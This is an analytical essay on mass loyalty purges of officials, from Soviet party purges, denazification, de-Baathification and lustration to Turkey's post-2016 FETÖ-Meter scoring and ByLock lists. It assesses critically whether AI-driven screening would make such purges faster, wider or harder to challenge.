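# AI-assisted loyalty screening and mass purges of civil servants and officers

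## What a political purge of officials is and how it proceeds

A political purge is the removal of many government officials or military officers because the ruler doubts their political loyalty. Purges have followed revolutions, failed coups and changes of government, and they vary widely in size. The Soviet Communist Party expelled about 5 percent of its members in 1930 and again in 1931, then between 17 and 22 percent in 1933–34, according to figures in Montagnes and Wolton's *Mass Purges* (2019), a theoretical study of purges in autocracies. The Chinese Communist Party under Mao expelled between 9 and 23 percent in its campaigns. The best-known recent case is Turkey's purge after the 2016 coup attempt.

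Every purge depends on loyalty screening, the sorting of officials by their presumed political allegiance. Committees, clerks and secret police used to do this with files, questionnaires and denunciations. Software can now read personnel records, messages and social media posts in bulk, and a government could use it for part of the screening. How much that would change purges depends on how they work and which parts used to be hard.

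### What counts as a purge

Some scholars count only removals that end in prison or death as purges, while others include plain dismissals and demotions, as the political scientist Austin Matthews notes in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*. Matthews proposes treating a purge as two decisions. The ruler first chooses whether to demote the target or expel him from the regime. If the ruler expels him, he then decides whether to leave him alone or to exile, jail or execute him.

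Researchers who study how new democracies deal with people who served the old dictatorship use the term "purge" more narrowly. Bates, Cinar and Nalepa's *Accountability by Numbers* defines it as disbanding a whole segment of an institution on the principle of collective responsibility, without distinguishing those who gave orders from those who followed them. Its examples include Argentina, where President de la Rúa dismissed more than 1,500 intelligence agents by cutting entire sections of the agency. Vetting, by contrast, checks individuals against set criteria. Albania's 1995 law barred former communist leaders and secret police informants from high office, but the paper classes it as vetting because it exempted anyone who had publicly broken with the official line.

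A ruler who doubts his officials can purge them by category or name by name. The distinction becomes less clear when a computer produces the names. A scoring system gives each person a separate result, so it looks like individual vetting, but the score may rest on little more than whom the person knows or where he banks.

A purge differs from other ways officials lose their posts. A dismissal for misconduct is based on something the person did, which the employer has to show. A layoff is made for budget reasons and eliminates the post itself. When an elected government replaces the last one's political appointees, the change is expected because allegiance was a condition of those jobs. In a purge, officials lose their posts because their allegiance to the current leader is in doubt, even though the posts did not formally depend on it. Purges also differ from reshuffles, the routine movement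 of ministers between jobs, though Baturo and Olar complain that studies of dictatorships lump the two together.

Rulers have reason to blur these distinctions. The usual charge in Soviet party purges was opportunism, meaning that a member had joined for the special shops and reserved positions, and Montagnes and Wolton point out that the charge may have hidden real opposition inside the party. Failure at work could also count as a political offence. Conversely, a government may present a political removal as a way to save money. Refilling the vacant posts suggests a political motive, because a government that only wanted to save money would have no reason to refill them, but it does not prove one.

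### The argument over tenure

Most modern states employ career civil servants, who are hired on merit and stay in post when governments change. Tenure is their right to keep the post unless the employer shows cause for removing them, usually with an appeal to an outside body. It is the main legal obstacle to a purge. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has issued unusually detailed statements both for and against tenure, less than two years apart.

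OPM (2024) based its case for tenure largely on history. Under the nineteenth-century "spoils system", a new president's party gave federal jobs to its supporters and removed the previous holders, which often led to incompetence and theft. In 1881 a disappointed office seeker shot President James Garfield. Two years later the Pendleton Act introduced hiring by competitive examination and forbade firing an official for refusing to give money or services to a party. President McKinley required "just cause" for removals in 1897, and Congress put much the same rule into law in 1912, requiring written charges and a chance to reply. Rights of appeal came later and were extended gradually. The agency also argued that officials who fear retribution stop giving candid advice, and that able people will not apply for jobs that depend on political favour.

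OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) took the opposite side, arguing that the whole nation elects the president and that he can carry out his promises only through officials to whom he delegates power. If those officials resist and he cannot remove them, it argued, the voters have lost their say. The agency also read the history differently, holding that the reformers of 1883 left dismissal easy on purpose. They thought examinations had taken away the motive for it, since a president who could not give the job to a friend gained little by firing the person who held it. Outside appeals began only in 1944, and then only for veterans.

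This is quite a good argument about patronage, but it does not cover a ruler who wants to remove a suspected opponent and would accept any competent stranger as a replacement.

OPM also reported that only 41 percent of federal supervisors were confident they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only 26 percent for poor performance. The health department, with some 90,000 employees, removed five, four and seven tenured staff for poor performance in three successive years. It is hard to believe that so few deserved it. But these figures concern idle or incompetent staff, and critics who wrote to the agency objected that they do not show that political obstruction is a problem. OPM replied that the research did not advise against the reform either, which is a weak answer. It also relied on reported cases of career staff working against directives. It then made career posts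 said to influence policy "at-will" under a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, so their holders can be removed without the usual procedures or appeal.

Both sides can be right about the facts. An adviser who tells a minister that a plan is illegal and an official who quietly blocks a lawful plan may look the same to the minister. Tenure protects both by requiring someone outside the minister's office to hear the case. The 2026 rule still forbids dismissal for party affiliation, but it leaves each agency to enforce the ban on itself. The dispute is therefore largely about who decides why a person was fired.

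### The steps and what made them hard

To begin a purge, a ruler needs a criterion for disloyalty, such as membership of a group, a signature on a petition or a missed production target. Loyalty cannot be observed directly, so every criterion is a proxy, and crude ones implicate loyal officials and overlook disloyal ones. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) warned in *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006) that removal by group affiliation punishes people who did nothing wrong and misses culprits who never joined the group.

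Gathering information comes next, and this was historically slow because people had to collect and read it one official at a time. Deciding was also slow because someone had to weigh each file. Some rulers have sped up decisions. Montagnes and Wolton recount that during the Great Terror of 1936–38, Stalin had panels of three, called troikas, decide cases and allowed convictions on a confession alone.

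Removing officials creates legal problems when they have tenure and physical danger when they are armed. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, calls eliminating strong rivals a double-edged strategy because it weakens people who could stage a coup later but may prompt them to stage one now. Lesser officials can also cause trouble, and OHCHR is concerned about the discontented former staff that a mass removal leaves behind.

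Appeals take time because each one reopens the evidence, sometimes before a judge whom the ruler does not control. Filling the empty posts is then limited by the supply of people who can do the work. After the fall of Manuel Noriega in Panama, all nine Supreme Court judges resigned, and the new court replaced 13 of the 19 judges on the appeal courts below it. About two-thirds of the 48 circuit judges also left. Almost none of the new judges at any level had been a judge before, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Bates and colleagues cite. Stalin had more candidates because hundreds of thousands of students graduated from Soviet state schools between 1928 and 1938. These graduates were the main beneficiaries of the purges.

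The main questions about artificial intelligence are whether it makes a purge faster, wider or harder to challenge. Speed depends mostly on how quickly a government can read the evidence and decide. Breadth depends on how many people it can examine and then do without. To challenge a dismissal, an official has to answer evidence on appeal that he may be unable to see or understand. AI cannot replace experienced judges missing from the courts, though it might take over some of the duties of other vacant posts.

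Montagnes and Wolton's model gives a theoretical reason to take seriously the prospect of purges becoming easier. In the model, a ruler has many subordinates, and only each subordinate knows whether he shares the ruler's aims. Each works on a project. Those who share the ruler's aims try harder and so succeed more often, but the ruler sees only whether each project succeeds or fails. He therefore purges from among those who fail. Each removal is harder for him than the last, so he stops when one more would be more trouble than a new recruit is likely to be worth.

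Suppose the ruler makes the punishment harsher. Everyone works harder, so those who still fail look more suspect, and he purges a larger share of them. This frightens the rest into working even harder, and the cycle repeats until he purges everyone who fails. Because of this cycle, a small change in how difficult it is to purge officials can come with a large jump in both the harshness of the purge and the number of its victims. If software made each removal slightly easier, the number of removals might rise sharply. This is an inference from a model that nobody has tested on a purge that used AI, and the model leaves out purges based on visible traits such as religion or ethnicity.

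### Loyalty against competence

A purge also changes what kind of person is left in office. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) is the standard account of why rulers put up with incompetent subordinates. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

The model involves a dictator, a vizier (his chief subordinate) and a possible plotter. The plotter, who may be strong or weak, offers the vizier a reward for changing sides. If the vizier joins a strong plotter, the dictator falls and the vizier receives the reward, but if the plotter is weak, the dictator survives and punishes the vizier. The vizier cannot be sure whether the plotter is strong or weak, and in this model competence means the ability to judge this well. Everyone acts out of self-interest. The dictator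 can offer only weak incentives for loyalty, since he may break a promise of reward once the danger has passed and can punish a traitor only if he is still in power.

In a hypothetical example, a vizier faces 100 plots, of which 40 are strong and would succeed and 60 are weak and would fail. He gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds, loses 20 by joining one that fails, and gets zero by staying loyal. An able vizier, who judges nine plots in ten correctly, takes 42 plots for strong ones, and 36 of them are. Joining all 42 would gain him 360 and lose him 120, so he betrays the dictator. A mediocre vizier, who judges six in ten correctly, takes 48 plots for strong ones, but only 24 of them are. Joining all 48 would gain him 240 and lose him 480, so he stays loyal. He is no fonder of the dictator than the able vizier is, but he judges plots too poorly to gain from betrayal.

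Whether the dictator is better off with an able vizier or a mediocre one depends on how threatened he is. Suppose his survival is worth 100 to him and the able vizier's better work is worth 10 a year. With the able vizier in office, 36 percent of plots bring the dictator down. If the chance of a plot in a given year is 10 percent, his expected loss is 3.6, which is less than the 10 he gains, so he should choose the able vizier. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected loss is 18, and he is better off with the mediocre one. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a plot is about 28 percent.

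Sonin called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), useful for a rough understanding but poor for exact forecasts. It fits generals and security chiefs, who may be able to decide whether a coup succeeds, much better than tax inspectors, who cannot. A ruler who replaces able tax inspectors with dull loyalists therefore needs some other reason.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In the paper, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be based on his prospects without the dictator. A competent subordinate has better prospects under the next ruler, so he has less reason to defend the current one.

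In both of these models, disloyalty is a decision that a person makes when the occasion arises. A search through his old messages could miss it, because last year there may have been nothing to find, but surveillance while he talks to the plotter could catch it. In the example above, if surveillance caught one betrayal in four before it succeeded, the able vizier would expect to lose by committing treason, and the dictator could risk employing him. Montagnes and Wolton instead assume that each subordinate has a fixed allegiance which he conceals, and on that assumption a search of the records could reveal it.

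Even then, people change their behavior to pass the test. Stalin complained that saboteurs hid by exceeding their production targets. A later paper by Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, models a ruler who can easily detect embezzlement by officials, who may be corrupt or honest. In the model, nobody steals during the campaign, and the share of corrupt officials is always higher after the purge than before it. Officials who know that software is scanning their messages for signs of disloyalty can be just as careful about what they write.

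## Mass vetting by questionnaire, rank and secret file

Governments have screened millions of people for loyalty by having them fill in questionnaires, checking their party rank, or looking up their names in secret police registers. These methods ran into different obstacles, and computers would help with some much more than others.

Most of these screenings followed the fall of a regime, and it would be unfair to equate them with an incumbent's removal of critics. The authorities in Germany in 1945 and in Prague in 1991 had good reason to fear that the old regime's servants would obstruct the new order or restore the old one. They also looked mainly at past ties to organisations that had collapsed, so officials did not become suspects for what they said afterwards. An incumbent hunting for critics looks for current opinions, so every official has to be careful what he says. But the procedures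 are much alike, and in Iraq politicians used a procedure meant for the fallen regime against their own rivals.

### Denazification by questionnaire

The Allies tried to remove Nazis from influential jobs mainly by using a questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*. American and British civilians drafted the first version in the spring of 1944 (Dack 2023, *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany*). It had 78 questions, and the longest section covered membership of the Nazi Party, the SS, the SA and 29 other organisations. The American version of May 1945 had 131 questions over six pages. Most civil servants had to complete it, as did people seeking responsible posts in leading private firms. Anyone who lied or left a question blank risked a military tribunal.

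Clerks could compare the answers with captured party and government records because the Nazi Party's membership registry had survived the war, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Denazification Questionnaire*. The clerks then picked out people whose answers meant automatic dismissal or arrest, and sorted the rest by degree of involvement.

Membership was therefore fairly easy to establish, but its significance in a given case was much harder to judge. Applicants could attach a CV, letters and sworn statements, and they sent in millions of pages, which the occupiers had to translate, authenticate and assess. Germans submitted more than 20 million questionnaires across the four occupation zones, and the Americans, or German offices under their supervision, processed 16 million of them. At half an hour each, those 16 million would have taken eight million hours, or a year's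 work for 4,000 people, before any hearings.

The backlog grew so large that in March 1946 the US military government handed the work to German-run tribunals, according to AICGS (2011), a research institute in Washington. Every adult in the American zone also had to fill in a shorter registration form, the *Meldebogen*, and about 13 million people did. The tribunals placed people in five categories: major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and exonerated people. They could impose fines, forced retirement or confinement in a labour camp, according to Berlin's AlliiertenMuseum.

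More than 950,000 hearings had taken place in the American zone by 1950, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Preparing for Denazification Hearings*, or about one for every 14 people registered. Nuremberg.Media's *Denazification Law Enacted* (2021) puts the number found guilty in some degree at roughly 613,000, just under 5 percent of those registered. Most were classed only as followers and typically paid a fine.

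The accused had to prove their good conduct, usually with testimonials from clergy, neighbours or, ideally, victims of the regime. Testimonials were easy to give, and so many people obtained one that Germans called them *Persilscheine*, after a brand of washing powder. Judges were harder to find, because the tribunals wanted people with a clean past and, if possible, legal or administrative training, and many lawyers and officials had had dealings with the Nazis.

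Many of the dismissed officials eventually came back. Some American officers and their German appointees had complained early on that the dismissals were hampering the administration, and the Cold War made a working West German state more urgent. Amnesties began during the occupation. West German laws in 1949 and 1954 returned hundreds of thousands of former Nazis to the workforce, and a 1951 law gave most officials who had lost their posts in 1945 a claim to re-employment.

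Historians have mostly called denazification a failure. Dack agrees that the questionnaire was a poor way to judge people, but argues that it permanently disrupted many Nazi careers and made millions of people account for what they had done. He measures success by whether Germans came to reject Nazism, which he judges from what they wrote during the screening. This is a reasonable test of whether a society changed, but it does not show that the questionnaire picked out the right people. The writers also had jobs to save, and Dack himself says the process encouraged them to rehearse a non-Nazi version of their lives.

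Today's software could have processed most of the paperwork in a small fraction of the time, translating the attachments, comparing each answer with the party registry and sorting the forms into categories. It might have detected that forty testimonials used the same phrases, but it could not have verified that a pastor had really seen his parishioner hide a Jewish family, and applicants could have used similar software to make every letter different. Faster sorting would also have sent cases sooner to tribunals that were short of judges. The Americans could have removed that bottleneck only by letting the software decide the cases too, with the false testimonials counted as evidence.

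### De-Baathification by rank

In Iraq, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the US-led occupation administration under Paul Bremer, used a simpler rule. Its Order No. 1 of 16 May 2003 dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment and barred them from returning. Full party members of any rank also lost their posts if they worked in the top three layers of management in a ministry, state company, hospital or school.

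Nobody knew how many people this would affect. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation into the war, collected estimates made at the time. John Sawers, Britain's representative in Baghdad, put the top three ranks at up to 5,000 people and all four at some 30,000. The Cabinet Office in London estimated 33,000, while Bremer worked with about 20,000. Iraq's de-Baathification commission later estimated 65,000 "top level" members at the time of the invasion, a figure that the British Home Office cites as coming from the most reliable source. The estimates varied so much partly because there was no official list of members. Dougherty (2014) reports in *De-Ba`thification in Iraq* that officials had to work out membership and rank from pay records or what other people told them.

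In May 2003 the argument was over whether the ban should include the fourth rank. Some Iraqi politicians wanted to include it because party privileges such as free housing began at that level. Sawers warned that a wide ban would be hard to administer and would invite false accusations. He also admitted that he did not know the party well enough to say at which level "real evil began". The CPA included the fourth rank, and he came to agree with the decision.

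Rank in the Baath Party was a poor guide to conduct. Many Iraqis had joined to get a particular job or better health care, or because they were afraid. *A Bitter Legacy* (2013), a study by the International Center for Transitional Justice, identifies dismissing people for their rank instead of their behaviour as a basic fault of the programme.

The CPA hoped to soften the rule through exemptions. Its review committees could consider whether a person had joined the party to support a family, had left it before its fall or was indispensable. Bremer said virtually all the directors-general for administration had received exemptions because they were needed to run the public payroll. In Kirkuk the American commander, Raymond Odierno, gave teachers and doctors an amnesty on his own authority.

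The CPA then let Iraqi politicians take over the vetting. A new commission under Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile, decided in September 2003 to cancel the exemptions already given to people of the fourth rank, and Bremer signed this into law in November. Procedures published in January 2004 allowed appeals by people of the fourth rank but not by those in the top three.

Schools suffered the most. ICTJ's *Iraq’s De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others* (2013) counts 16,149 dismissals from the education ministry by June 2004. The Iraq Inquiry gives a lower figure of 12,000 for primary and secondary education in late May. Of those 12,000, about half had won their appeals (4,600) or were expected by officials to win within days (1,300). Winning an appeal did not guarantee a job, because some posts had been filled and returning teachers had to compete with about 6,000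 colleagues whom Saddam had dismissed for political reasons. In Najaf and Nasiriyah, local political groups blocked the appeals altogether.

The Inquiry concluded that Order No. 1 made Iraq harder to rebuild, because it removed administrators and added to the unemployed and angry people the insurgency drew on. The CPA's director of operations thought critics exaggerated the harm, though he conceded that he had no evidence for this. According to a RAND study that the Inquiry cites, about 10,000 people left office in the first three months, fewer than the number of senior jobs that normally change hands with a new American administration. The comparison is not very reassuring, since a new American president has people waiting to take those jobs. The order's effects are also hard to separate from those of the looting and the disbanding of the army, which happened at about the same time.

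The law's later use is easier to judge. By 2010 the incumbent prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, was conducting a purge under it, seven years after the fall of the dictatorship it was written against. Before that year's election the commission disqualified more than 500 candidates. Dougherty reports that the Iraqi National Movement, al-Maliki's strongest challenger, lost over 70, while the two main Shia lists together lost 50. Chalabi and Ali al-Lami, who ran the commission, were candidates on one of those lists. An appeals panel reinstated only 26 candidates, according to Carnegie Endowment's *De-Baathification Saga Verdict* (2010). Al-Maliki also removed hundreds of intelligence and security officers, most of them Sunnis, on doubtful de-Baathification grounds and largely replaced them with members of his own party.

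The commission's methods had become haphazard. In 2007 American diplomats reported that it investigated people only after a tip or when it happened to remember that someone might have been a Baathist. It did not show people the evidence against them.

A clerk with a reliable list could have applied a rule about rank, but Iraq had no such list. Software could have assembled a probable one from payrolls and other records, but each entry would have been a guess, and officials could have used it to dismiss people quickly. The danger was still visible in 2025, when the commission reviewed nearly 8,000 parliamentary candidates. It barred 335 of them, according to Shafaq News' *Audit complete* (2025), and Rudaw's *Over 780 disqualified from Iraq's November parliamentary vote over Ba'ath ties* (2025) gave the number as 370 a few days later. Another 404 cases involved similar or identical names, and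 staff had to check documents and interview people to confirm their identities. A program that matched names without the interviews could have wrongly flagged more people than the commission correctly barred.

Software might have helped with the appeals, since many depended on facts such as a date of resignation or a mistaken rank. It would not have stopped politicians from cancelling the exemptions or local groups from blocking reinstatement.

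### Lustration by secret file

After 1989 the new democracies of Central Europe, unlike Iraq, inherited enormous registers of names from the secret police. Lustration means barring people tied to a fallen regime or its secret police from public posts. Czechoslovakia's lustration law of October 1991 automatically barred senior Communist officials, secret police officers and anyone the police had registered as a collaborator from a list of posts. Anyone who held or wanted a listed post needed a certificate from the interior ministry, whose staff looked up the name. The ban was to last five years, but the Czech Republic later extended it indefinitely. The ministry issued several hundred thousand certificates, and only a few percent recorded a link that led to a ban.

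This was quick, but it relied on the secret police having kept honest records. Officers were under pressure to recruit, and some registered people who had never agreed to collaborate. They also destroyed many files in December 1989, often leaving only the register entry, with no reports or signed pledge to check it against. Until the Constitutional Court struck out the category in 1992, the law also covered "candidates" for collaboration, who might not have known that the police were interested in them. Jan Kavan, a dissident who had spent years in exile in London and who became foreign minister in 1998, had to fight an accusation of collaboration from 1991 until a court cleared him in 1996.

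Poland's 1997 law instead required senior officials, judges and candidates for parliament to declare whether they had worked for the communist security services. Those who admitted it could legally keep their posts, though voters or superiors might think worse of them, but anyone who lied faced a ten-year ban. This approach is fairer to people who made a small compromise decades ago, and it makes blackmail less useful. But the state still needed the files to prove that someone had lied, and the accused often had trouble reading them. In *Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found a politician's trial unfair partly because he could study the classified file only in a secret registry and could not take his notes away. A year earlier, in *Turek v. Slovakia*, it had criticised courts for requiring a man to show that the police had broken their own secret rules when they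 registered him.

In the former East Germany, public employers asked for their staff's records from the archive of the Stasi, the secret police, and decided case by case. Employees could challenge these decisions in the labour courts. This process took longer, but the Stasi had often kept informants' handwritten pledges and reports, so an employer could see what a person had done.

The European Court set clearer limits in *Polyakh and Others v. Ukraine* (2019). A 2014 Ukrainian law imposed a ten-year ban on people who had held certain senior posts for at least a year under President Viktor Yanukovych, whom protesters had driven from power, and put their names on a public register. Five civil servants complained, and the Court found that Ukraine had violated their right to private life. The authorities had not asked what any of them had done in office, and the Court was not convinced that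 such harsh and broad measures were necessary. It accepted that a state may use lustration to protect its democracy from hostile officials, but not for revenge. Yanukovych had won an election, so serving under him was weaker evidence of hostility to democracy than a career in a communist secret police force.

The main difficulty in lustration was telling whether an entry was true. Looking up a name was never the slow part, so a faster search would have gained little. Where the files survive, software might help with checking entries. It could compare all the recruits one officer registered, look for reports he had copied from elsewhere, and check whether a supposed informant could have known what the reports contain. Archivists can do this too, but each person takes them a long time. Where only the register survives, there is nothing to check it against, and a score based on it would repeat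 the officer's claim while making it look like an independent finding.

### The American loyalty programme

President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees and applicants in March 1947, although no regime had fallen in the United States. The fear behind the checks had some basis, because Soviet agents had worked in several government departments during the war. But the programme examined people's present allegiance, as West Germany's 1972 decree on radicals later did, and membership of a left-wing association could count against them.

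The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checked each name against its files. If it found something unfavourable, agents investigated the person fully, including by talking to neighbours and colleagues. A loyalty board in the person's agency then decided the case, and a central review board heard appeals. At first a board needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone was disloyal. From 1951 a reasonable doubt about their loyalty was enough, and boards reopened closed cases.

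By 1953 the government had checked more than 4.7 million people, and about 26,000 cases had gone to the boards. Only about 560 people lost or were denied a job because they were found disloyal, but about 6,800 resigned or withdrew their applications. Estimates for 1947 to 1956, which include the stricter programme that replaced Truman's, are about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. The figures do not show how many of those who resigned may have had something to hide and how many probably could not face the expense and disgrace of a hearing. In 1950 the chairman of the review board told a Senate committee that the checks had not uncovered a single case of espionage.

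Hearings were of limited use to the accused because the FBI protected its informants. Dorothy Bailey, who worked for the federal employment service, lost her job over reports that she was a Communist. She denied the reports, but neither she nor the board members knew who had made them. An appeals court upheld her dismissal in 1950, and the ruling stood when the Supreme Court split evenly the following year.

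The name check was clerical work even in 1947. The full investigation was expensive, so the FBI kept it for people on whom it already had information. Software that reads messages and social media posts could make a rough equivalent cheap enough to apply to everybody. If such an investigation wrongly marked one loyal employee in a hundred as disloyal, it would make at most 260 mistakes among the 26,000 people whose cases reached the boards, but about 47,000 among 4.7 million. That is more than all the cases the boards got through in some six years.

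## Officer scores and ByLock lists in Turkey's purge after 2016

Turkey's purge after the failed coup of July 2016 reached every part of the state, and officials found many of their suspects in records that banks, phone companies and ministries already held. They rated military officers with a points-based spreadsheet nicknamed the FETÖ-Meter and drew up lists of people who had supposedly used a messaging app called ByLock. The spreadsheet added up marks that people had chosen, and the lists came from matching one set of records against another, so neither was AI in the modern sense. But unlike the FBI's interviews with neighbours, these methods could cover hundreds of thousands of people at once. Much has since emerged about how they went wrong.

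### The coup attempt and the decrees

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters bombed parliament, blocked the Bosphorus bridges with tanks and fired on the crowds that opposed them. More than 250 people died, according to government figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The attempt collapsed within hours. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) cites a military count of 8,651 soldiers who took part, about 1.5 percent of the armed forces.

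The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher then living in Pennsylvania. The Gülen movement was a religious network with schools, businesses and newspapers, and it had many admirers among educated, conservative Turks. The government calls it FETÖ, from the Turkish for "Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation".

During a two-year state of emergency, the cabinet could dismiss officials by listing their names in an annex to a decree. The grounds were membership of a terrorist organisation or some "connection" to one, and the decrees gave no reasons for individual cases. One decree of 1 September 2016 removed 50,875 people, more than half of them from the education ministry. By the end of the emergency, the decrees had removed 125,678 people, including 13,682 members of the armed forces.

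Military dismissals continued afterwards. In April 2021 the defence minister put the total since the coup attempt at 21,650, with 3,157 more cases under way. The total was two and a half times the number of soldiers who took part in the attempt by the military's count, which included cadets and private soldiers.

The purge moved quickly at first more because of the decrees than because of any computer. The authorities suspended Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, one week after the coup attempt. A week later, the local prosecutor asked the police to find out whether he and other teachers who had lost their posts belonged to the movement. Turkish courts held that they had no power to review the decrees, and the special commission that eventually heard appeals did not exist until 2017.

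### Looking for a hidden network

The government argued that it faced a secret organisation inside the state. According to the indictment against Yalçınkaya, the movement recruited bright pupils through its tutoring centres and student houses, stole examination questions to get its people into public service, and placed them in the police, the courts and the army. There they allegedly worked in cells of no more than five, each under a "brother" and unaware of the other cells, and fabricated evidence to get rid of rivals. Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), a pro-government account, describes earlier mass trials of officers as shams that let the network jail its opponents and promote its own people.

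Turkey's National Security Council had been calling the Gülen movement a threat since February 2014, so Erdoğan did not invent the suspicion after the coup attempt. Turkish police later reported that 52 judges who had worked on those trials were ByLock users, as were 5,922 of the 8,723 people charged with belonging to a hidden structure in law enforcement. These figures rely on the ByLock list, so they cannot confirm it. In 2008 Turkey's top criminal court had upheld Gülen's acquittal on terrorism charges, and the Gülen-linked union that Yalçınkaya, a teacher, joined in 2014 was legal at the time.

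Members of a secret network do not carry cards, so investigators looked for indirect signs. Turkut and Yıldız, drawing on Council of Europe and Turkish government documents, list eleven kinds of evidence behind the dismissal lists:

- payments to Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement, or to companies that the decrees had closed
- use of ByLock
- police or secret service reports
- social media contacts
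- websites visited
- donations to organisations that the decrees had closed
- having lived in a dormitory run by one of those organisations
- sending children to a school that the decrees had closed
- subscriptions to Gülenist or other closed periodicals
- membership or a managing role in a closed trade union, association or foundation
- information from colleagues or neighbours

People do most of these things for ordinary reasons. Yalçınkaya said he had opened his account at Bank Asya because a school project, run jointly with the education ministry, paid him through it. In February 2014, after Gülen had allegedly called on his followers to rescue the bank, the account received a deposit of 3,110 lira, or about 1,020 euros. The trial court took the deposit as obedience to the call, although the bank's records did not show who had made it. The bank kept its licence until a week after the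 coup attempt. If thousands of customers moved their savings into a struggling bank in the same month, that would be decent evidence that many were answering an appeal, but it would not identify which ones.

### Marks for officers

The navy screened its officers separately, using the FETÖ-Meter. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, then head of the navy's personnel department, designed it in Excel and called it a "decision support program" for uncovering hidden Gülenists. A special unit began using it on 11 September 2016, eight weeks after the coup attempt. Yaycı picked the staff himself, partly from officers who had been defendants in the trials that the government now calls shams. These former defendants might well recognise the network's methods, but they also had a grievance.

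Yaycı said that the unit needed only a written request to get data from an institution. According to the state news agency, Anadolu, it collected data from sixteen ministries and twenty-five other public bodies. It received 19 million lines of banking data from the state's deposit insurance fund and went through the phone and internet records of about a million mobile numbers. The unit did all this on the basis of an order from the navy's commander. The Americans in Iraq never had comparable data. By September 2018 the system had examined 810,000 people, counting serving officers, retired officers and their relatives, and Daily Sabah reported that it had identified 4,500 suspects in the navy and 600 civilians who supposedly acted as their handlers.

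Nedim Şener, a pro-government journalist, published the scoring card in a 2018 book, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. The evidence for the marks therefore does not depend on the word of the people Yaycı helped to remove. The card had 58 main criteria and more than 200 sub-criteria, though Yaycı later put the totals at 97 and about 290.

An officer with a total below 1 was to be watched. A total from 1 to 1.999 meant a thorough investigation, one from 2 to 2.999 meant suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more meant dismissal.

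A single item could be enough to decide a case. Using or downloading ByLock scored 4, donating to an organisation that the decrees had closed scored 3, and belonging to a closed trade union scored 2. An account at Bank Asya scored from 0.05 to 2. A report from an informant through official channels scored only 0.01.

Officers also received smaller scores for details of their private lives. Marrying within six months of meeting, or after a very short engagement, scored 0.05, on the theory that the movement arranged marriages for its members. A divorce in 2015 or 2016 scored 0.15, and a holiday planned before the coup attempt scored 0.2. An "abnormality" in an officer's health records could add as much as 0.8. Two former officers told Turkut and Yıldız that having a disabled child also counted, but both had heard this from others, and it is not among the published criteria.

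The oddest marks are those for a good career. An officer could score for each of the following without having done anything disloyal:

| Item on the card | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|
| High graduation grade | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Service as aide or chief of staff to a senior commander | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A NATO post or another post abroad | 0.10 | 0.30 |
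| Study at the academy for general staff officers | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.65 | 2.20 |

This officer's score falls in the band for suspension or dismissal if his unit gives him the highest mark in each range, but with the lowest marks he scores 0.65 and the navy only watches him. The card also had a mark for an officer's conduct during the coup attempt, which started at 1.8, presumably for suspicion alone of having taken part. An officer whom the navy suspected of joining the coup could therefore score lower than one whose marks all came from a successful career.

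These marks had a rationale. If the network stole examination questions and its senior members promoted their juniors, Gülenists would be more common among officers with excellent records than among other officers. But able officers who had nothing to do with Gülen would be more common there too. Adding up the marks makes this problem worse because the five items are not independent evidence. Good grades help an officer get into the staff academy, which leads to jobs beside senior commanders and posts abroad, so the items mostly measure the same thing, that his superiors thought well of him.

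The marks for relatives could spread mistakes from one person to another. The card counted relatives to the third degree and beyond. A relative dismissed by decree could add as much as 2.5 to an officer's score, and a relative who had used ByLock could add as much as 2. If the ByLock list wrongly included an officer's brother, the brother could lose his post, and the officer could then fall in the band for dismissal as well.

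A low score did not clear anyone. Şener wrote that it was almost impossible to score zero, and that the authorities had investigated even people who did. This follows from the idea that the network's members hide well, since a clean record could then mean either innocence or caution. But a score that cannot clear anyone does not help to tell loyal officers from disloyal ones.

### How much the scores decided

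Very probably, not every military dismissal since the coup attempt was based on the FETÖ-Meter, although Turkut and Yıldız write that all of them were. The journalist Cevheri Güven, a fierce critic of the system, counts 3,934 expulsions from the navy by December 2020 and links 2,620 of them, about two-thirds, to the software. The share was presumably lower in the army and air force, because the system began in the navy and the army had its own tool, SORI.

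Their interviews also need some caution. They spoke to ten former navy officers found through personal contacts. All ten were living in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers, and all denied any link to Gülen. People in that position have good reason to deny it, and ten is too few to show what was typical. But some of what they said can be checked against documents. One showed his interviewers a navy document that listed reasons for his dismissal, including high marks from commanders linked to the movement, service on interview committees and a suspicious marriage process. Another said the navy had cited his master's degree from Purdue University in the United States, his score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English examination and his work as a military attaché. These reasons match items on the published card quite closely.

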